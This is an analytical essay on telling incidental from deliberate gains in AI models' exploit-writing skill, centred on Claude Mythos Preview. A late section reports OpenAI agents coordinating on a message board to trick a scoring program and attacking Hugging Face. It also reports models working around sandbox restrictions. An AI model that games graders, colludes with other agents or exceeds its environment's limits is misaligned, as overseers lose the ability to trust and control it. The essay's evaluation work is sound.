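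Developers do not have to say in either the European or the Californian public summary which checkpoints they compared or why they chose the one they released. A company could pick a checkpoint for its security score and still describe its training data accurately in both summaries.

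## What evidence separates incidental from deliberate change?

An improvement in a domain is deliberate if the developer intended to improve the model in that domain and the training it chose for that purpose caused the improvement. One can be true without the other. For example, a developer might add security exercises that don't improve the model, or a model's security score might rise because its training data included an archive of vulnerability reports that the developer hadn't noticed. Most evidence bears on only intent or only cause, so an evaluator needs to know which one still lacks evidence.

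The table ranks kinds of evidence by how well each, if gathered carefully, could show whether a change was incidental or deliberate. Outsiders can rarely obtain the strongest kinds.

| Evidence | What it can show | Who can obtain it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Whether an ingredient caused the rise | The developer | Says little about intent; costs so much that developers rarely repeat it |
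| Audit of training data and tasks | What the developer trained on, and sometimes why | The developer or a regulator; anyone, if the data is public | Finding material doesn't prove that it had an effect |
| Scores at successive checkpoints | Whether the rise began when the domain's tasks did | The developer; anyone, if the checkpoints are public | Several parts of training often change together |
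| Equal practice before testing | Whether practice could account for a lead | Anyone able to train the models | The added practice may teach the skill itself |
| Tracing outputs to training examples | Which examples pushed the model toward an answer | Anyone with the model's weights and data | Relies on rough approximations |
| Pattern across sub-skills | Whether gains cluster on particular kinds of task | Anyone with detailed scores | Answer formats can produce the same pattern |
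| Fresh tasks | That the model didn't recall the answers | Anyone with access to the model | Can't rule out practice on similar tasks |
| The developer's word | What the developer says it intended | Everyone | Vague wording and an interest in the answer |

### Ablations

The most direct test is to train the model again without the security exercises. A test that needs less compute is to train two copies from the same late checkpoint and include the exercises in the final stage of only one. Comparing the copies measures what the exercises add to a model that can already program well, which is usually the point in dispute. It doesn't measure what the model learned from security text in pretraining.

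One pair of runs may not be enough. If runs with the same setup vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two runs has a standard error of 2.8 points, and a 5-point difference could be due to chance. Three runs of each kind would reduce the standard error to 1.6 points but triple the cost.

Comparing a model before and after a whole stage of training is easier, but it measures the combined effect of everything in that stage. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares Cisco's security model, Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning, before and after reinforcement learning. The model's score for naming the type of weakness behind a vulnerability rose from 69.5% to 75.3%. But security tasks made up only 39.7% of the data in that stage, while 41.1% was practice at following instructions and the rest was maths. Attributing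 the 5.8-point gain to the security tasks would require another run without them.

Developers already run ablations to choose their training data, and the records can show intent as well as cause. *XekRung Technical Report* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security model that Alibaba built on its general model Qwen3-8B. The team varied the proportions of code, maths, general text and security text, then scored each mixture on security and general tests. A developer that picks a mixture because it raises security scores has targeted security, even if most of the mixture is ordinary code. If a regulator could request only one set of documents from a developer, the records of these experiments might be a good choice.

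### Audits of data and tasks

An auditor with access to the training tasks can compare the share that involve security with the share in an unselected collection. Suppose 2% of ordinary bug-fixing tasks involve a security hole. If about 2% of a developer's training tasks do too, they were probably included incidentally as part of the programming data. If 15% do, someone probably chose them, and purchase orders or design documents might show why.

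Most published audits look for test questions reused in training, not for evidence that a change was deliberate. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, about five million pairs, to find shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. This is a thorough way to find reused questions. But the project set out to improve command-line work, and its tests include three versions of Terminal-Bench, so the improvement on Terminal-Bench would be deliberate even if the audit found no overlap.

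Targeting can be even harder to see in pretraining data. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that turns benchmark questions and their answers into short documents, then favours web pages that resemble those documents. The chosen pages needn't contain any test questions, and each could have appeared in an ordinary web crawl. To detect the targeting, an auditor therefore needs the developer's filters and scoring rules as well as the data.

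Outsiders can check some of this evidence for fully open models. Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, was trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. If someone claimed that Pythia had picked up a skill without seeing examples of it, a critic could search the Pile for them.

Outside researchers can't search the full training data of the openly described security models. Cisco released the weights of Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning but trained it on proprietary data. XekRung's data includes Alibaba's internal documents, security logs and product records. Both also build on general models whose pretraining data is not public. Pythia's data can be searched, but the model dates from 2022 and is much too weak to write a browser exploit. Searching its data can therefore test ideas about how skills arise, but it can't explain a frontier model's score.

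### When did the score rise?

Suppose a developer introduces security exercises at step 6,000 of a 10,000-step run. If the security score stays at 42 until then and climbs to 60 afterward, while maths and programming keep improving at the same pace as before, the exercises are the obvious cause. If the score had instead risen from 42 to 55 by step 6,000 and then to 60 by the end, the exercises would probably explain only about 5 of the 18 points gained.

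Real training schedules are less tidy. In the middle stage of XekRung's training, Zeng and colleagues gradually increased the share of long, multi-step tasks, such as simulated break-ins:

share at step t = lowest share + (highest share − lowest share) × σ((t − T/2)/τ).

Here T is the number of steps in the stage, σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and τ sets how gradual the change is. The training examples also got longer during the stage. If a security score rose smoothly over the same period, the new tasks, the longer examples or the additional training could each explain it.

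The timing also depends on the question format. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracked when a model could use facts in different kinds of task. The model could use them to complete sentences from about step 70,000 and to answer multiple-choice questions from about step 99,000, but it could judge whether statements were true only in the third stage of pretraining, which taught it to handle long texts. An evaluator who used only true-or-false questions could wrongly conclude that the model learned the facts in that stage.

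Developers already have much of this evidence. Anthropic bases its risk decisions partly on "trends observed during training" across several model snapshots. Publishing those snapshots' security scores and the step at which each kind of task entered training would take little work compared with an ablation. The scores would be especially informative if the developer had changed only one part of the training at a time.

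### Tracing an answer to its sources

Several methods estimate how much each training example contributed to an answer. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) lists the main ones. Influence functions estimate how the model's parameters would differ without a given example, so nobody has to retrain the model. Another method, TracIn, follows the example's effect through the saved checkpoints:

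influence = Σ η × (g_train · g_test).

To estimate a training example's influence on a test answer, researchers multiply the step size by the dot product of the two gradients at each checkpoint, then sum the results. The same product determines transfer and forgetting. A positive sum means that training on the example made the test answer more likely. Researchers could calculate this sum for a successful exploit to see whether the most influential training examples were security exercises or ordinary debugging.

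Repeated material can distort the results of these methods. If a thousand reports explain the same trick, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets little credit, even though the model might fail if all of them were removed. Data Shapley addresses this by averaging each training example's contribution over different combinations of the other examples.

The method also divides credit between ingredients that strengthen each other. In the earlier example, a model scored 40 with neither extra programming nor security tasks, 45 with the programming, 44 with the security tasks and 60 with both. Programming adds 5 points on its own and 16 on top of the security tasks, so its Shapley value is the average, 10.5. The security tasks add 4 points on their own and 15 on top of the programming, for an average of 9.5. The two values add up to the 20-point rise. But this split is a convention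 for sharing credit, and removing the security tasks from the full mix would lower the score by 15 points, not 9.5.

Tracing a frontier model's behavior to its training data involves billions of parameters and trillions of tokens, so researchers have to approximate heavily. An exploit may also take hundreds of steps, and it isn't obvious which of them to trace. The results are therefore best treated as leads. If tracing points to a set of security exercises, the developer can train a copy of the model without them and see whether the skill disappears.

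### Which sub-skills improved?

Outsiders can often see scores on many narrow tasks within a domain. If general progress caused those scores to rise, related tasks that were equally hard to begin with should improve by broadly similar amounts. Targeted practice should instead produce larger gains on the tasks the model practised.

XekRung and Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning are examples of deliberate change, because their developers openly trained them for security. XekRung was trained on 5 billion tokens of security text, about 300,000 example answers and 120,000 reinforcement learning problems, 70% of them about security. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning started from a version of Meta's Llama that had been trained on 8 billion tokens of security text. Its developers then trained it on about two million example answers, just over a quarter of them about security, before applying reinforcement learning.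 The table compares each model with a general model of the same size and family.

| Security test, score in % | Qwen3-8B → XekRung-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct → Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Name the type of weakness behind a vulnerability | 54.5 → 77.3 | 53.1 → 75.3 |
| List the attack techniques in a threat report | 25.4 → 73.4 | 13.2 → 49.1 |
| Rate a vulnerability's severity | 84.2 → 92.1 | 81.1 → 85.6 |
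| CyberMetric (quiz on security standards) | 88.7 → 90.7 | 85.1 → 84.3 |
| SecBench (broad security quiz) | 88.6 → 88.9 | 74.9 → 72.5 |

XekRung's reinforcement learning had a separate reward for each of the first three tasks, and its scores on them rose by an average of 26 points. Its average gain across 11 of the other 12 security tests was about 2 points. Part of the difference arises because Qwen3-8B already scored almost 89% on both quizzes, which left little room to improve. But the Llama model had plenty of room to improve on SecBench, and the security-trained model did slightly worse.

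Another sign that a small model was trained on a particular task is that it beats a much stronger model at that task alone. Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning scored 75.3% at naming security weaknesses, ahead of GPT-5's 72.8%. On questions that require several steps of security reasoning, it scored 41.1% and GPT-5 scored 64.3%, so general ability is unlikely to explain both results.

The test left out of XekRung's average shows how this evidence can mislead. On multiple-choice questions about cyber threats, XekRung scored 70.5% and Qwen3-8B 37.6%, an apparent gain of 33 points. But Yang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the same benchmark and got 64.9%. The difference probably comes from the testing conditions, such as the required answer format or whether the model could reason before answering. Most of the apparent gain may reflect an unusually low starting score. Someone looking for peaks would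 have mistaken that gain for evidence of targeting.

The size of a gain is also a poor guide to whether it was deliberate or incidental. Developers openly trained Foundation-Sec-8B-Reasoning for security, but its largest gain during reinforcement learning was on HotpotQA, a test the training didn't target. Its score on HotpotQA, which asks questions that require combining several documents, rose from 9.6% to 54.8%. The largest security gain was 9.7 points, on a test with only 60 items. Yang and colleagues think the earlier version had enough knowledge but followed instructions badly.

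General scores don't reliably reveal targeted training either. XekRung's average on 15 security tests rose from 72.0% to 81.0%, while its average on 35 general tests fell only from 73.3% to 72.5%. Individual general scores changed much more: SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, fell 13.6 points, and MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, rose 8.2. A developer can mix in enough general training to keep the general average almost level, so a steady average is weak evidence that the developer didn't target security.

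All of these results come from quizzes and short analytical tasks. Zeng and colleagues postponed tests of longer, multi-step security work until they had a larger model. Deliberate training on a wide range of exploit exercises might produce a much smoother pattern. A sharp peak could also arise by accident if the training data included an unnoticed archive of reports about one kind of bug.

### Fresh tasks and familiar kinds of task

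Claude Opus 4.8 almost certainly couldn't have memorised the answers to the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which took place after nearly all of its training data was collected. But its training could have included decades of earlier olympiad problems, many of which are on the web with full solutions. A high score shows that the model can solve new problems of this kind, but not whether Anthropic trained it on ten similar problems or a hundred thousand.

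*How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation* (2025) also distinguishes contamination by particular test questions from overtraining on a type of task.

Cisco's results show that new test questions can rule out memorisation without showing whether a model was trained on the skill being tested. Yang and colleagues built a new version of the test in which the model names the weakness behind a vulnerability, using mostly entries from 2025. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score by 5.8 points on the old test and 6.0 on the new one. Memorised answers can't explain the gain on the new test, which is good evidence that the model acquired a real skill. But the training included security tasks, so the gain on new questions isn't evidence that the improvement was incidental.

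A better test of practice would change the kind of task as well as the questions. An evaluator could invent a small programming language, plant flaws in programs written in it, and ask models to exploit them. A model that had practised only on browsers would lose much of its advantage, while one with broader skill should keep more. But such a test takes a lot of work to build, and deliberate training on varied exercises could also produce broad skill.

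### Giving every model the same practice

Another approach is to accept that models have trained on the test task by different amounts, and to equalise that training before the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, first posted by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues in July 2024, proposed this approach and studied 56 models that had only been pretrained, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At the same computing budget, models released after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 points on MMLU and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

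The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 maths problems. Afterward, older and newer models differed by only about half a point on each test, well within what chance could produce. Older models had gained much more from the fine-tuning, presumably because they had previously been trained on less similar material.

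Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also deliberately recreated the gap by training one copy of each older model for the test tasks. These copies led the others by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, similar to the newer models' leads. After both sets of copies received the same further training for the tasks, the leads shrank to 0.6 points.

Perhaps the most convincing result came from changing only the form of the questions. On ARC, a school science test, newer models had no lead over older ones when scored by which answer they gave the highest probability as a continuation of the question. With the same questions presented as multiple choice with options A to D, newer models led by 12 points. Switching MMLU from lettered options to the continuation form reduced their lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Memorised answers should have helped in both forms, so the newer models had mainly got better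 at answering lettered questions.

To remove most of the lead, the practice has to match the test fairly closely. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, equal practice reduced the lead only from 3.6 points to 2.4. Most of the practice questions had four options. When the researchers cut the test to four options, practice reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, and the remaining lead was not statistically significant. On GPQA and MuSR, two newer tests that a public leaderboard's organisers had chosen as free of contamination, small leads disappeared almost entirely after practice. This is further evidence that familiarity with a test can raise scores even when none of its questions have leaked.

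Older models caught up after practice, which shows that practice is enough to close the newer models' lead, but something else could have created that lead. Better general data might have taught newer models to handle questions with lettered answers, and older models could still have caught up by practising. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues acknowledge that their causal interpretation assumes that fine-tuning works much like practice during pretraining, and that the models receive so much of it that earlier differences no longer matter. The developers' own reports, which began to mention instruction data in pretraining around late 2023, support this interpretation.

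Zhang and colleagues later extended the method by giving 61 models equal training for each of 24 benchmarks and measuring how similarly the benchmarks ranked them. Average agreement between the rankings rose from 0.52 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* describes a method that needs no separate practice set. The model first trains on one question with a known answer, then on the test's own questions, using its most common answer to each as the target. Beforehand, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had trained for mathematical reasoning scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After every model received this training, the gap almost disappeared. But models trained to imitate the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept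 an advantage, so the method doesn't make all models equal.

*Leaderboard Incentives* models benchmarking as a game in which developers can spend resources to raise their scores. It proves that under ordinary testing no set of choices is stable, because some developer can always gain by changing its own. If all models get equal practice before the test, there is exactly one stable outcome under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality.

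Nobody seems to have published this kind of comparison for exploit writing in frontier models. Suppose a new model leads its predecessor by 20 points on a security test, and the developer then trains both on the same three thousand security exercises. If the lead shrinks to 4 points, the new model's earlier training on similar exercises could explain most of the original lead. If it is still 18 points, such training is an unlikely explanation. Developers are the obvious people to run this experiment, because outsiders would need permission to train the models and the training would make at least one model better at breaking into computers.

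### How much is a denial worth?

The developer's statement ranks last because it is so easy to make, but it is sometimes the only direct evidence about intent that outsiders have. Its value depends on how often a developer would say the same thing if it were false.

Suppose an evaluator starts at even odds that a new model's rise in security score was deliberate. The score is far above what the model's general capability predicts. The evaluator thinks 45% of models with deliberate security training would show such a jump, compared with 15% of other models, so the jump is three times as likely under deliberate training. The developer then denies having trained for security. The evaluator expects 70% of developers to deny it when the change was incidental and 10% when it was deliberate, so the denial is seven times as likely if the change was incidental.

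Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by these ratios:

odds of deliberate training = 1 × 3 × 1/7 = 3/7.

Odds of 3 to 7 are a probability of 30%. The denial has outweighed the jump.

Suppose a more sceptical evaluator thinks that 35% of developers who had trained deliberately would issue the same denial. The denial is then only twice as likely if the change was incidental. The odds of deliberate training become 1 × 3 × 1/2 = 3/2, a probability of 60%. The two evaluators agree about the scores but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how much to trust developers. A more specific denial could narrow that disagreement, because a developer would take a bigger risk by issuing it falsely.

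The multiplication also assumes that, for a given cause, the jump doesn't affect the chance of a denial. That may be wrong, because a developer with an alarming result has more reason to call it unintended. A denial that follows a large jump may therefore deserve less weight than one published routinely for every model.

An audit would help much more than arguing about the developer's honesty. Suppose an auditor would find a suspicious number of security tasks in 90% of cases where the training was deliberate and 10% of cases where it wasn't. Finding them would multiply the odds of deliberate training by nine, raising the first evaluator's probability from 30% to 79% and the sceptic's from 60% to 93%. If the auditor didn't find them, the odds would be divided by nine, and the probabilities would fall to about 5% and 14%. Either way, the two evaluators would agree on which explanation is more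 likely, even if they still disagreed about the denial.

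## Was Claude Mythos Preview's jump in security skill incidental?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at attacking software. The company said this skill was a side effect of general progress, while some outsiders suspected it came from training on security tasks. Anthropic has published no audit or ablation that would settle the dispute, so the arguments rely on test scores, the wording of Anthropic's statements and the results of later models.

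### How big was the jump?

Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control of the program another 29 times. The model's system card lists 250 attempts, which makes the success rate about 72%. The test left out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer.

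Anthropic found that almost all of the 181 successes used the same two bugs, whichever crash the model was supposed to start from. A model that learns to exploit either bug can therefore go from failing nearly every attempt to passing most of them. But Mythos Preview also beat earlier models after Anthropic removed those two bugs, and its lead was just as clear on wider tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas et al., 2026) reports its results on the 898 known vulnerabilities in ExploitGym. Anthropic also ran each model from about 7,000 starting points in open-source software and graded the worst crash it could cause on a scale from 1 to 5.

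| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 67%, later revised to 74% | 83% |
| Open-source software, crashes at grades 1 and 2 | about 250–275 | 595 |
| Open-source software, full takeovers (grade 5) | 0 | 10 |
| ExploitGym, working exploits | 15 | 157 |
| Firefox, working exploits | 2 | 181 |

The model got moderately better at reproducing flaws and causing crashes, but at least ten times better at turning flaws into attacks. Memorised answers can't explain all of this improvement. Cheng and colleagues tested the model on 12 smart contracts whose vulnerabilities became public only after its training data ended, and it exploited every one within eight attempts.

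### What did Anthropic deny?

Right after describing how well Mythos Preview writes exploits and how severe a crash it can cause, Carlini and colleagues wrote that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model to have these capabilities. This is a fairly clear denial that exploit writing was a goal of the training. It gives much less information about which tasks and data Anthropic used, or how it chose the checkpoint.

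Anthropic had trained an earlier model in some computer security skills. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) says that a small research team worked on making Claude Sonnet 4.5 better at finding vulnerabilities, patching them and testing simulated systems for weaknesses. The team "deliberately avoided" work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation. Anthropic also said it would keep improving its models' defensive skills.

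If that work continued, Anthropic could have trained Mythos Preview to find and patch vulnerabilities and still truthfully denied training it to exploit them. No public information shows whether Anthropic did this. But defensive training could have contributed to the jump, because the model's patching and exploiting skills improved together.

The Sonnet 4.5 case is also a reason not to assume a general explanation is complete. That model's system card attributed its higher security scores to general progress, yet Anthropic also credited the dedicated team's work for the model's security skills. Both causes may have been real, but a reader of the system card's explanation alone would have missed the deliberate one.

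Mythos Preview's training data included at least some writing about attacks. When Carlini and colleagues asked the model to exploit known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. This is weak evidence that Anthropic targeted security in training, but it means some of the skill drew on security text as well as on general ability. I found no sign that Anthropic chose the released checkpoint for its security scores, and no statement ruling it out.

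### The case for deliberate training

Soon after the announcement, an AI researcher outside Anthropic proposed that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on attacking and defending software. The researcher called this highly speculative and had no inside information. The argument runs as follows:

1. Security suits reinforcement learning unusually well. There is a huge supply of open-source software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is much easier than devising one.
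2. Anthropic had most of what it needed. It had already built secure environments for training models on programming, and its safety tests included security tasks that it could turn into exercises.
3. The gains were uneven. They were enormous in security, substantial in programming and smaller in most other areas.
4. A larger pretrained model usually improves moderately at many things. A sharp rise in one domain usually comes from building tasks for that domain and rewarding success on them.

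On this account, security training was the main cause of the jump. Mythos Preview was also a much larger model, and its programming skill mattered because it let the model succeed at security tasks often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

The first two points are hard to dispute. Carlini and colleagues say that automatic tools can reliably tell real memory bugs from false reports, and all 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox were real. ExploitBench's graders also work without a human judge. But this shows only that Anthropic could have trained on security, since the same tools would be just as useful for testing a model without that training.

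The unevenness of the gains is better evidence. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an exploit takes six ordinary programming steps and two security steps, and that Opus 4.6 gets each programming step right 90% of the time. Its success rate of about 0.8% on the Firefox test then implies that it gets each security step right only 12% of the time. Mythos Preview succeeded in 72% of attempts, so even with perfect programming it would need to get each security step right 85% of the time. In this example, better programming alone can't explain the jump, so the model must also have improved at the security steps.

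It could have done so without practising them. A larger model may remember more of the exploit write-ups in its pretraining data, and better reasoning may help it adapt a known technique to a new bug. The calculation also treats the attempts as separate problems, although most of the successes used the same two bugs. The calculation is therefore evidence against the idea that Mythos Preview was simply a better programmer, but it can't distinguish the effect of security training from that of better pretraining.

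Trends also suggest that something specific to security changed. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of the security tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering, using data published by METR, a research non-profit. The similar pace fits the idea that security skill had been growing along with programming skill.

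Mythos Preview was well above the security trend, whereas including it in the software data shortened the doubling time only from 4.2 to 4.0 months. This comparison is rough, because one model can't change a long trend much and AISI's longest tasks were too easy for the newest models. Still, it suggests an extra improvement in security skill.

The claim that gains elsewhere were smaller is less well supported. In one of Anthropic's tests, models speed up code that trains a small language model. Anthropic reran this test in June 2026, and Mythos Preview made the code about 61 times faster, compared with 31 times for Opus 4.6. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key ideas on an unpublished machine-learning problem, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. These results show that the model also improved a great deal at work unrelated to attacks. Both tasks involve a lot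 of programming, though, so the results don't contradict the claim that the gains were largest in security and coding.

The fourth point has exceptions. During reinforcement learning, for instance, Cisco's security model made its largest gain on a reading test that the training didn't target, largely because it had become better at following instructions. Sharp rises are a reason to suspect targeted training, but they can also occur when a model overcomes a single obstacle that had been making it fail.

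The same researcher predicted that other laboratories, including those that publish their models' weights, could probably match Mythos Preview within a year. The researcher expected the main obstacle to be building the security exercises, not training an equally large model. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the first open-weight model to reach that level came from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which published its weights in November 2026. Claude Mythos 5 is the slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, so the prediction's timing was right.

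But the success of this prediction is weak evidence about the cause. The Institute had estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in offensive security, and the new result was broadly in line with that. Moonshot AI would probably have caught up at about this time whether security skill came from special exercises or from better general models.

### Similar scores at two companies

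OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached a similar level of security skill within weeks of Mythos Preview. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of expert-level security challenges set by the UK's AI Security Institute and Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%.

The Institute also tested both models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. The simulated network had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that either model could break into a well-protected company.

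The Decoder reports that the Institute saw the results as part of a wider trend, in which attack skills emerge as a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and programming. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says that if broader advances are driving the gains, the risk may rise even when developers don't optimise their models for attacks. The "if" is important because the Institute saw only the finished models, not how they were trained.

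If exploit writing is a side effect of general ability, two companies with equally capable models should develop it at about the same time, which would explain the similar scores. But the scores would also be similar if both companies had decided to train for security, since both had the same public software to practise on, similar resources and many of the same customers. One company might even have trained for security while the other gained the skill through a stronger general model.

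OpenAI directly trained GPT‑5.3‑Codex to find vulnerabilities, and GPT-5.5, which came later, may well have benefited from similar training. GPT-5.5's score is therefore poor evidence that such skills arise without that training. Better evidence would be a model that reached the same level from a third company that could document using no security tasks in training.

### Two versions of one model

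Part of the apparent tie came from comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff the first version on February 24, and some outside testers received an early snapshot. The version partners received on April 7 was much stronger, according to Epoch AI.

The AI Security Institute's (AISI) own results also changed. In its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of its 32 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It did not complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system. A newer checkpoint that AISI tested later completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. By then, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, up from two in the earlier press account.

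Ten attempts are too few for a precise comparison. If two equally good checkpoints completed "The Last Ones" nine times in twenty attempts between them, the newer one would have six or more of those nine completions almost one time in five. The gain on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely. Small differences in the Institute's other results call for the same caution. Mythos Preview scored 73% on expert tasks in the Institute's first evaluation but 68.6% according to the later press account, a wider gap than the one between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

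Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 do not tie on harder tests of exploit writing. On ExploitBench, when the testing software prompted models to keep trying, Mythos Preview completed an average of 9.90 of the 16 steps and GPT-5.5 completed 4.44. If security skill follows general ability, Mythos Preview must have been either much more capable than GPT-5.5 in general or unusually good at applying its ability to exploits.

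The two checkpoints could help explain the jump. The early version was already a working assistant, so Anthropic had presumably finished pretraining it. Any improvement between the versions would then have come from later training or luck. Anthropic says it adjusted the training several times to stop the model from taking reckless actions, such as working around restrictions to finish a task. Those adjustments weren't aimed at security skill, but Anthropic hasn't described everything else that changed between the versions.

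AISI again tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 and found the model about as good as Mythos Preview at security, although it didn't complete "Cooling Tower". The released version could have been better than the one AISI tested, so someone who compared that result with the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview might mistakenly think that Mythos 5 had lost a skill.

### Can a skill be incidental if its parts were deliberate?

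Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's jump in security skill to improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, all of which developers work hard to produce. Drew Breunig's *Models Are Designed to Persist, Reason, and Coordinate* makes the same argument about OpenAI's agents, which attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test in July 2026.

OpenAI gave an agent an impossible ExploitGym task. The agent looked for ways to cheat and found a message board where over a thousand agents were working together to trick the scoring program. Breunig objects to news reports that treated this as the agents' own idea. Developers had trained such models to work for hours, write down plans and divide work among several agents. OpenAI's job advertisements describe training "persistent, proactive intelligence" that can operate computers and collaborate with other agents.

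OpenAI had also noticed that persistence could cause trouble. Its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a secure environment, while a newer one often kept looking for a way around them. The attack surprised Breunig, but the abilities behind it did not.

The argument partly applies to Mythos Preview. A security skill built from programming, planning and persistence can be incidental in the sense that nobody aimed at security, even though developers deliberately trained each component. Such a skill is also foreseeable. Anthropic wrote in October 2025 that Claude's ability to find and exploit vulnerabilities had been a by-product of building generally useful assistants. After that, the company could hardly call further growth accidental, even if it never used a security exercise in training.

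Persistence alone doesn't account for the exploits, though. On ExploitBench, urging Mythos 5 to keep trying raised its average only from 10.44 steps to 10.75. With the same encouragement, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged just 5.56. If giving up early had been the weaker model's main problem, the encouragement should have closed more of the gap. Breunig's argument better explains why an agent would try to break out of its environment than why Mythos Preview knew how to build a browser exploit.

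### What later models suggest

Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview at security. When Anthropic compared the two on the Firefox test, Mythos 5's success rate was 88.4% and Mythos Preview's was 70.8%. Neither the summary nor the security chapter of the Mythos 5 system card says whether Anthropic trained the model for security. The security chapter of the Mythos Preview card doesn't repeat Carlini and colleagues' denial.

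By contrast, Anthropic said that it had not specifically trained either Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 for security. Opus 5 is the best public evidence that Mythos Preview's jump could have been incidental, because Opus 5's 52% success rate on the Firefox test is far closer to Mythos Preview's than to Opus 4.6's. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, a model can acquire most of this skill without training aimed at security.

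Anthropic trains its models partly on text generated by other models, and Opus 5 came after both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5. If its training data included their work on difficult programming tasks, Opus 5 could have learned some of their security habits from it. Deliberate security training of an earlier model would then have improved Opus 5's security skill, even though nobody trained Opus 5 on security. Anthropic hasn't said which models generated the text.

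The Mythos models have also stayed ahead in security. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all of its security tests, although a difference in size could explain that just as well as security training.

### What would settle it?

The two hypotheses lead to different predictions about things Anthropic could check:

| Evidence | If the jump was a by-product | If security training caused it |
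|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning tasks | Security tasks are about as common as in an ordinary collection of programming work | Security tasks are far more common, and some reward working exploits |
| Scores during training | Security rises along with programming and reasoning | Security rises faster once the security tasks begin |
| Early and April checkpoints | Other difficult tasks improve about as much as security | Security improves much more than other tasks |
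| The same security practice for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 remains far behind | Opus 4.6 closes much of the gap |
| Flaws in an invented programming language | Mythos Preview keeps most of its lead | Its lead shrinks, unless the training was very varied |

The list of training tasks would be the most useful record, because the dispute is mainly about what it contains. Anthropic could keep the tasks private and still publish separate counts of those that involved finding, patching and exploiting vulnerabilities. If all three counts were close to zero, deliberate security training would be an unlikely explanation for the jump. A large number of exploit tasks would contradict the natural reading of Anthropic's denial.

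The result would be hardest to interpret if the training included many tasks about finding and patching flaws but none about exploiting them. Anthropic's denial would then be accurate, but the defensive training might still have caused much of the jump. To find out, Anthropic could train two copies of a checkpoint from before those tasks began, one with the defensive tasks and one with ordinary programming tasks of similar difficulty in their place. If both copies became equally good at writing exploits, the skill would be a by-product of general training. If only the copy with the defensive tasks became good at it, the defensive training would have produced the skill.
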